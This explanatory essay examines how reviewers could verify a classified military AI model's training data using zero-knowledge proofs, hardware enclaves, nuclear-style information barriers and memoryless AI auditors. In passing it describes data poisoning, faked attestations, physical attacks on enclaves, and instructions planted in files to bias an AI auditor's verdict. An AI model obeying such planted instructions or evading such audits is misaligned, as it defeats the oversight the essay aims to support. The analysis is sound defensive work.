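The times are not directly comparable because the systems ran on different hardware and prove different things. But checking a proof is always quick, and most of the time goes into making it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a survey with new measurements, reports that proving a low-rank fine-tuning step takes roughly 1,000 times as long as the step itself.

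Suppose the program in the hypothetical case trains on each of the million records once and needs new commitments for every record. At the speeds Liao and colleagues measured, one graphics processor would need about nine years to prove the training of their 3-billion-parameter model, and about 25 years for the slowest of their 13-billion-parameter models. A thousand processors sharing the work could finish in three to nine days. If the weekly update held 5,000 new records, three to seven processors could keep up.

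So proving the first training run takes a lot of computing power, but proving updates takes a manageable amount, at least for models of this size. The most capable models are probably far larger. Low-rank fine-tuning is also the easy case, and proving an update to all the weights would take much more computing power. Classified networks were already short of advanced chips in 2026.

The proofs also depend on certain mathematical problems remaining hard to solve. The system built by Liao and colleagues relies on the discrete logarithm problem. Someone with a large enough quantum computer could solve it and forge a proof. Xia and colleagues describe alternatives based on hash functions that would probably be safe from this attack.

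### Data that was used and data that is sound

A proof of training establishes that a particular dataset produced a particular model. If that dataset included the 250 fabrications, the proof would still be valid, and the model would have learned them. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues list as one of their system's main limitations that it does not protect against an attacker who manipulates the data.

The second step, the agreed questions, comes somewhat closer to testing soundness. An auditor can ask for the result of any calculation on the committed data and receive a proof that the answer is right. A reviewer of the military model could ask how many records lack a valid signature from the agency that collected them, or whether any source counts more than ten times in training. In the hypothetical case, the second question would detect the source whose reports the program counts twenty times.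 But this works only for questions that can be written as calculations, and no calculation on the data can establish whether an agent met a minister last Tuesday.

A zero-knowledge proof also hides everything except the answer, but the answer can reveal a secret. If a reviewer asks how many agents' reports concern a certain ministry, a proof that the number is 500 is as damaging as a leak. The scores that Liang and colleagues prove carry the same danger, because an unusually good score on a particular text suggests that the model trained on it. A program could add noise to its answers and prove that it had done so honestly. The limits on differential privacy would then apply again, and with ε at 1 the reviewer would have at most a 13.6% chance of catching the source.

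Proofs are more useful once somebody has discovered the lie by other means. The program could retrain the model without the 250 fabricated reports, commit to the new dataset, and prove that the dataset contains none of those reports and that the new model was trained on it. The reviewer could then confirm that the fabricated reports were gone without reading any reports, learning who the source was, or taking the program's word for it.

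## Reviewing the data inside a secure enclave

A cryptographic proof can confirm a calculation on secret records, but judging whether a report is true requires reading it. Software could read it inside a hardware enclave, a protected part of a processor that hides its data even from the machine's operator, and release only the kind of answer both sides had agreed to in advance. In 2026, outside testers examined a commercial Google model this way without seeing its weights or revealing their questions to Google. Secret training data would be harder to review. None of the trials described below involved such data, and a military program would keep the machine in its own building, where the enclave's protection is weakest.

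### Guarded buildings and protected chips

The term "secure enclave" has two meanings. One is an accredited facility, a building or data centre that officials have approved for holding a given class of secrets. Its guards, locks and isolated networks control who comes in and what they can carry out. The Pentagon's 2026 plan to train companies' models on classified data relies on such facilities.

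An accredited facility makes it harder for reviewers to leave with a copy of the records, but it does not ease the shortage of cleared reviewers. In the hypothetical case, a machine-learning expert who reads the records there still needs a clearance and access to all three compartments, and still becomes the forty-first person who knows. If the only competent candidate works for the program, the facility does not make another one available.

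A hardware enclave controls what software may reveal. The reviewer receives an answer without seeing any records, so the review need not give another person access to them. In practice, a military program would also need a physical enclave, which controls who may enter, because a machine that processes compartmented records has to be in an accredited facility.

### How a review would work

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how the enclaves in Intel and AMD processors work. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to create a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with it, then destroys the key when the enclave stops.

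For attestation, the chip calculates a hash of each layer of software as it loads, then uses the signing key to sign a report listing all the hashes. A reviewer can compare these with the hashes of the software that should be running. This works best if the software is public and rebuilding it from source code always produces an identical file. Otherwise the reviewer knows that some fixed piece of software is running, but not what it does.

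In the hypothetical case, a review could go as follows:

1. The training team gives the reviewer some invented records in the same format as the real ones, and the reviewer uses them to write a test.
2. The program's security officers read the test's code and check that it can release only the agreed answer, such as pass or fail. Both sides approve it.
3. The team starts the enclave. The reviewer sends it a new random number, and the chip includes that number in its signed report, so the team cannot reuse an old report.
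4. The reviewer checks the signature and the hashes.
5. The team sends the encrypted records and the model into the enclave, which confirms that the records match the dataset the team committed to earlier.
6. The test runs, the answer comes out, and the enclave shuts down.

The reviewer may want to hide part of the test, because a team that knew what it looked for could prepare the data to pass. Trask and colleagues let each side conceal some of its code if the concealed part uses only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave. This suits a company that wants to protect trade secrets. It is riskier for a program with a human source, because hidden code can affect the answer. If the hidden code checked whether any report came from a certain ministry, a "pass" or "fail" would reveal the secret without using a forbidden function. The program's security officers would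 probably insist on reading the whole test.

Whoever hosts the enclave can switch it off. If a review were going badly, the host might shut it down, blame a technical fault and start again, so an unfinished review would have to count as a refusal.

### Trials with AI models

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran a small trial in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the trial in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret one, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time writing, checking and approving the code.

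In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) measured the costs with a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. They ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests in an Amazon enclave. The enclave could not use a graphics processor, the kind of chip that normally runs AI models, and the researchers had to compress the model to make it fit.

| | Enclave | Ordinary processor, no enclave | Graphics processor, no enclave |
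|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers on a safety test | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Using the enclave cost about 48 times as much as using the graphics processor. The reported figure of 21.7 times matches the ordinary processor without an enclave. Most of the difference came from the lack of a graphics processor, since the enclave only about doubled the cost. Compressing the model probably explains much of the drop in correct answers.

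Newer graphics processors also have enclaves. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum) announced that Google had used one to let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI audits, tested it with prompts that no model had ever processed, covering dangers such as cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the responses.

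Trask and colleagues report that such an enclave adds less than 5% computing overhead, but this is Nvidia's figure for its chips, and the pilot did not measure it. They also give no scores for Gemini. The pilot is good evidence that a large company and its testers would entrust real secrets to an enclave, but it does not show how well an enclave review finds faults.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) argues that the method needs large gains in efficiency before it can work for the most advanced models. Trask and colleagues, writing after the Gemini pilot, instead consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck. But the pilot ran Flash Lite on a single graphics processor and did not attempt to link many together, as models with more than a trillion parameters require.

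Computing power should not be a serious obstacle in the hypothetical case. At about 1,000 tokens each, the million records contain about a billion tokens. At the speeds Schnabl and colleagues measured, their enclave would need 17 years to process them, but a graphics processor that ran 5% slower inside an enclave would need about two months, and sixty could finish in a day. A weekly update of 5,000 records would take one graphics processor about seven hours. These figures are rough because models usually read faster than they write, and a more capable model than Llama-3.1-8B would be slower.

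All three trials tested a finished model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTune, a system that checks how a model was fine-tuned. The trainer keeps hashes and saved copies from the whole run, and the customer picks a small part of the run to check. An enclave then repeats that part and compares the results with the trainer's records. Like a zero-knowledge proof, this checks how the training was done, not whether the training data is true.

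NIST is also working with OpenMined on private evaluations and plans to use the results to develop voluntary standards. These might shorten the negotiations that took up most of the 2024 trial.

### When the host owns the machine

Chip makers designed enclaves mainly for customers who rent computers from a company they don't fully trust. Trask and colleagues explain that the protection holds as long as the company running the computer and the chip maker do not conspire against the customer.

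In the Gemini pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation reports. The testers could not inspect all the software in the enclave, because replacing Gemini's proprietary code with public code would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew about this and accepted it. The testers therefore had to trust Google more than they would have in an ideal design. A reviewer of a military model would have to trust the host at least as much, since the host would control the building as well as the machine.

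In 2025, researchers showed that physical access to a machine can be enough to defeat the leading enclaves. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* credits Daniel Genkin, a professor there, with revealing major weaknesses. According to SecurityWeek, one of the attacks works against the latest products from Intel and AMD and breaks attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors. Intel and AMD replied that they do not design these products to withstand physical attacks. Schneier (2025) objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that enclaves are supposed to protect against physical access.

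In a military review, the weakness threatens the reviewer more than the source. The training team already has the records, so it has no reason to break into its own machine. But it could fake an attestation and send the reviewer a "pass" from a test that never ran. The reviewer has no physical access to the machine, so they could not use the weakness to read the records. The main danger to secrecy would be a technician who maintained the machine but was not read into all three compartments.

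Faking an attestation would take deliberate fraud. But the British dossier overstated the evidence partly because experts could not see a key report, and the A-12 program suffered from over-optimistic contractors and from staff who hesitated to challenge their superiors. An enclave might still stop a hurried team from skipping a test or running it on the wrong dataset, even if a determined forger could defeat it.

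The reviewer could ask for physical safeguards too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which considers how countries could check one another's use of AI, requires hardware that nobody can alter without leaving traces. It suggests sealed server cases and protected video cameras, and notes that a chosen verifier could perhaps take over the chip maker's role of approving software. In the hypothetical case, the inspector general's staff could seal the machine and watch it by camera. They could do this without reading any records, though they would have to enter the accredited facility.

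Moving the machine to the reviewer's building would solve the problem of faked results, but it would also give the reviewer the physical access needed to attack the enclave and steal the records. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on chips from different manufacturers, so that someone who distrusts one manufacturer can rely on another. They warn that a broken enclave on any one of these chips could then leak the data. This risk is smaller if all the machines stay in the program's own facility.

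Attestation also depends on digital signatures, because anyone who could forge a chip's signature could fake its report. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm, so their announcement doesn't show whether the weaknesses affect any chip's signatures. They said that NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. A program that buys machines for years of use should at least find out which signature scheme the chips use and whether the manufacturer can replace it.

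### Lessons from nuclear inspections

Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s. Before a country dismantles a nuclear warhead under a treaty, inspectors want to know that the warhead is real, but the measurements that would prove this could also reveal its design. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurements, compares them with agreed criteria and shows inspectors only the result. The Norwegian research foundation NORSAR (2012) says that in the simplest case this result is pass or fail.

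The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002 in a project called the Trilateral Initiative. American experts demonstrated a prototype at the Los Alamos laboratory in June 1999. It checked containers for agreed properties, such as the presence of weapons-grade plutonium. According to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, the two governments called the project a success when they ended it and left each country to negotiate inspections with the agency, but those negotiations never took place.

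In 2007, Britain and Norway began jointly developing an information barrier. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so letting its inspectors learn how a warhead works would have breached the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An outside expert on military AI may similarly be competent to inspect the evidence but not legally allowed to see it. *The United Kingdom Norway Initiative further research* (2015) reports that work on the barrier continued from 2010 to 2015.

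Both sides have to trust the same device. The host worries that it will store or transmit secrets, and the inspector worries that it will show "pass" for any object. Its builder or the last person to handle it could rig it. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that an information barrier shifts the problem from checking the warhead to checking the barrier. Checking the barrier is extremely hard with modern electronics, because a chip can have millions of parts too small to see with X-rays.

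Kowitt and colleagues therefore built a barrier with no digital parts. It has about 500 ordinary components, each large enough for either side to X-ray or take apart, and only 15 of them ever carry the full signal from the detector. They used highly enriched uranium to represent a genuine warhead part and depleted uranium for a fake. The results differed by six standard errors, a gap that chance would produce only about once in a billion tests. But the samples were simple plates, and the researchers left out some measurements because the neutron source had been unstable. They also note that no country has yet verified the dismantlement of another's warheads under a treaty.

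They also describe a way to choose equipment that both sides can trust. The inspector supplies several copies of the instrument, the host takes all but two apart, and the inspection uses the remaining two interchangeably. If the inspector had tampered with two of ten copies, the chance that both would escape disassembly would be 1 in 45. A military program could buy servers this way, but taking apart eight of ten servers would provide much less assurance, because an AI processor has billions of transistors and nobody could check them all.

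In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that avoids recording the secret. The host secretly gives each detector a starting count, chosen so that a genuine warhead brings every detector to the same total. The inspector sees only these totals, which look the same for any genuine warhead. The inspector also decides at random which detectors to use on a reference warhead and which on the object under inspection, so a host who set the starting counts to suit a fake would probably get caught. The researchers tested the idea in computer simulations.

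This method and the one that Kowitt and colleagues used both need a genuine warhead for comparison. Inspectors can get one, for example by choosing a deployed weapon at random, because a country that relies on its weapons is unlikely to deploy fakes. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no equivalent of the physical measurements and objective standards that nuclear inspectors use.

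Training data has no reference object either. An older dataset that reviewers had accepted could not serve as one, because intelligence is most valuable when it contains something new. A test that rejected every departure from last year's records would reject a true report of a new missile as well as a fabricated one. An enclave could still check agreed properties, as the Trilateral Initiative did. For example, it could check whether every record has a valid signature, but that would not show whether the records are true.

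### An AI reviewer that keeps no memory

A language model could at least make an informed judgment. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025), by Google researchers, proposes using a capable model as a trusted third party that receives both sides' secrets, releases only restricted output and retains nothing afterwards. In the hypothetical case, such a model could read all three compartments, notice that the intercepts contradict the human source's reports, and return "fail". The enclave's copy of the records would disappear when it shut down, whereas a human reviewer would remember the source for years.

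Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, built a prototype in which an AI auditor reads private files and answers an outsider's questions with only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Rowstron tested it on the code of 21 published papers, asking whether the code implemented a given paper and whether it had produced that paper's results. The auditor never concluded either when it was given the wrong paper. Five of its answers about the right papers were unexpected, but they seemed correct when a person checked them. Each audit took about 20 to 85 minutes.

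The experiment was less secure than a review of intelligence would have to be, because Rowstron emulated the enclave on an ordinary computer and the auditor sent material to a Google model outside the enclave. A smaller model could run inside, but would probably reason less well. The auditor was also inconsistent on matters of judgment. Three of the questions concerned only the quality of the code, but 18 of the 63 answers to them changed when Rowstron swapped the papers and kept the code the same. If a military reviewer were that inconsistent, a team whose dataset failed could run the review again in the hope of a different result.

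### How much a few answers can reveal

Rowstron limits each session to about 40 questions. Each question has four possible answers, so the outsider learns at most 80 bits of information, far too little to reconstruct a model's weights or a large file.

Yes-or-no answers can be enough to identify a spy. Each answer can halve the number of suspects, so 33 well-chosen questions could single out one person among the 8 billion alive. An outsider who already suspected that the spy worked in a ministry with 500 employees would need only nine. The program would therefore have to approve the questions in advance or allow only one overall verdict.

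Even a single "fail" reveals that something is wrong with the data, though not where. Because the answer is exact, it avoids the detection limit that differential privacy imposes but also lacks the protection it gives. Choosing to disclose that much seems reasonable for the program, because a verdict on a million records from many sources reveals very little about any one of them. Separate verdicts on small weekly updates would reveal more.

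### Whether an AI would notice the lies

Direct evidence is lacking on whether a reviewer could recognise fabricated intelligence in training data. In experiments by Egler and colleagues, an AI auditor did best when it could both read the training data and test the model, and an enclave could allow both. But a plausible lie about a missile would be harder to recognise than the attacks in those experiments.

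An AI that reads every report can make up for poor judgment of individual reports by counting how many it flags from each source. Suppose 2,000 sources each supplied 500 reports, one source invented half of its reports, and the AI recognises only one fabrication in ten while wrongly flagging 1% of honest reports. It would flag about five reports from an honest source and about 28 from the fabricator. A rule that failed any dataset containing a source with 20 or more flags would catch the fabricator about 94% of the time. The chance that any of the honest sources would reach 20 flags is less than one in a thousand.

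The calculation assumes that the AI's mistakes are independent, which is optimistic. An honest source with an unusual subject or a bad translator could collect dozens of false flags, while a skilled fabricator might collect none. A fixed counting rule is still better in one respect than asking the AI for a general impression, because evidence can get lost when the AI summarises. In the sabotage experiment by Treutlein and colleagues, an AI auditor found clear evidence against two saboteurs and then lost it while summarising.

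The enclave gives the outside reviewer better grounds to believe the result, but it does not help the AI detect more. The training team could run the same AI and the same count without one.

Another danger, which Rowstron acknowledges, is that the owner of the files could plant instructions in them telling the auditor to give a favourable answer. A filter blocks everything except the four permitted answers, so planted instructions could change a verdict but could not make the auditor output the files. Rowstron's main defence against a changed verdict is a signed record of everything the auditor reads, which could later expose the instructions. This might deter a company that would have to answer for it in court. But foreigners write many of the messages in an intelligence dataset, and an American audit log would not deter a foreign intelligence service from planting instructions in its own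 communications.

### Faults that both models share

An AI reviewer may have the same blind spots as the model it reviews. If both learned from public text that a certain country cannot build long-range missiles, both might doubt a true report that it has built them and accept a false report that it hasn't. Related models may also have picked up traits from one another through harmless-looking text.

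Rowstron's experiment was open to this problem. Rowstron judged the auditor, which used Google's Gemini 3 Pro, by comparing its answers with those of Gemini CLI, a coding tool that ran on the same model. Any mistake that Gemini makes consistently could appear in both sets of answers and look like agreement.

Using a model from a different company would help, and the Pentagon has agreements with several. Suppose each of two AI reviewers misses 20% of fabricators. Both will miss the same fabricator 4% of the time if their mistakes are independent, and 20% of the time if their mistakes are identical. For models from different companies, the rate is probably somewhere in between, since they are trained on much of the same public text.

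### Who would check the AI reviewer

Attestation can show which AI reviewer is running, but not how well it reviews. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes a partial solution for software whose owner wants to keep it secret. One enclave runs automated checks on the source code, including an audit by an AI, while another builds the finished software from the same code. Signed reports from the two enclaves then show that the running software came from code that passed. This could establish that the software around an AI reviewer has no hidden way to leak records, but not that the AI can detect a fabricated report.

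To find that out, somebody would have to test the AI on cases with known answers. Intelligence agencies could mix reports from fabricators they have already caught with reports that later proved true. If they had 50 such fabricators and the AI caught 45, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%. Even that range would probably be too favourable, because the fabricators agencies caught are likely to be easier to spot than those they missed. Preparing the test would require access to the old reports, so only a few cleared experts could do it.

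It would be safer to use a general model as the AI reviewer and give it background documents inside the enclave than to train it on secret intelligence to improve it. The documents would disappear when the enclave stopped. Training would make the reviewer another classified model with its own training data, and it would then need a second reviewer.

People would also have to settle disputes. In Rowstron's design, the outsider receives only the answers, while the owner of the files gets an encrypted log of the AI auditor's reasoning that nobody else can open. If a military model were reviewed this way, only the training team could find out why its dataset had failed. If the team insisted that the auditor was wrong, an independent person with access to the compartments would have to read both the log and the disputed reports.

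Such a person would have much less to do than a reviewer who read every update. If the AI failed one weekly update in twenty, that would be two or three a year. One cleared specialist could perhaps handle that for several programs, though someone would have to arrange the access before the first dispute. The specialist would also have to read some of the updates that passed, or nobody would find out what the AI had missed.
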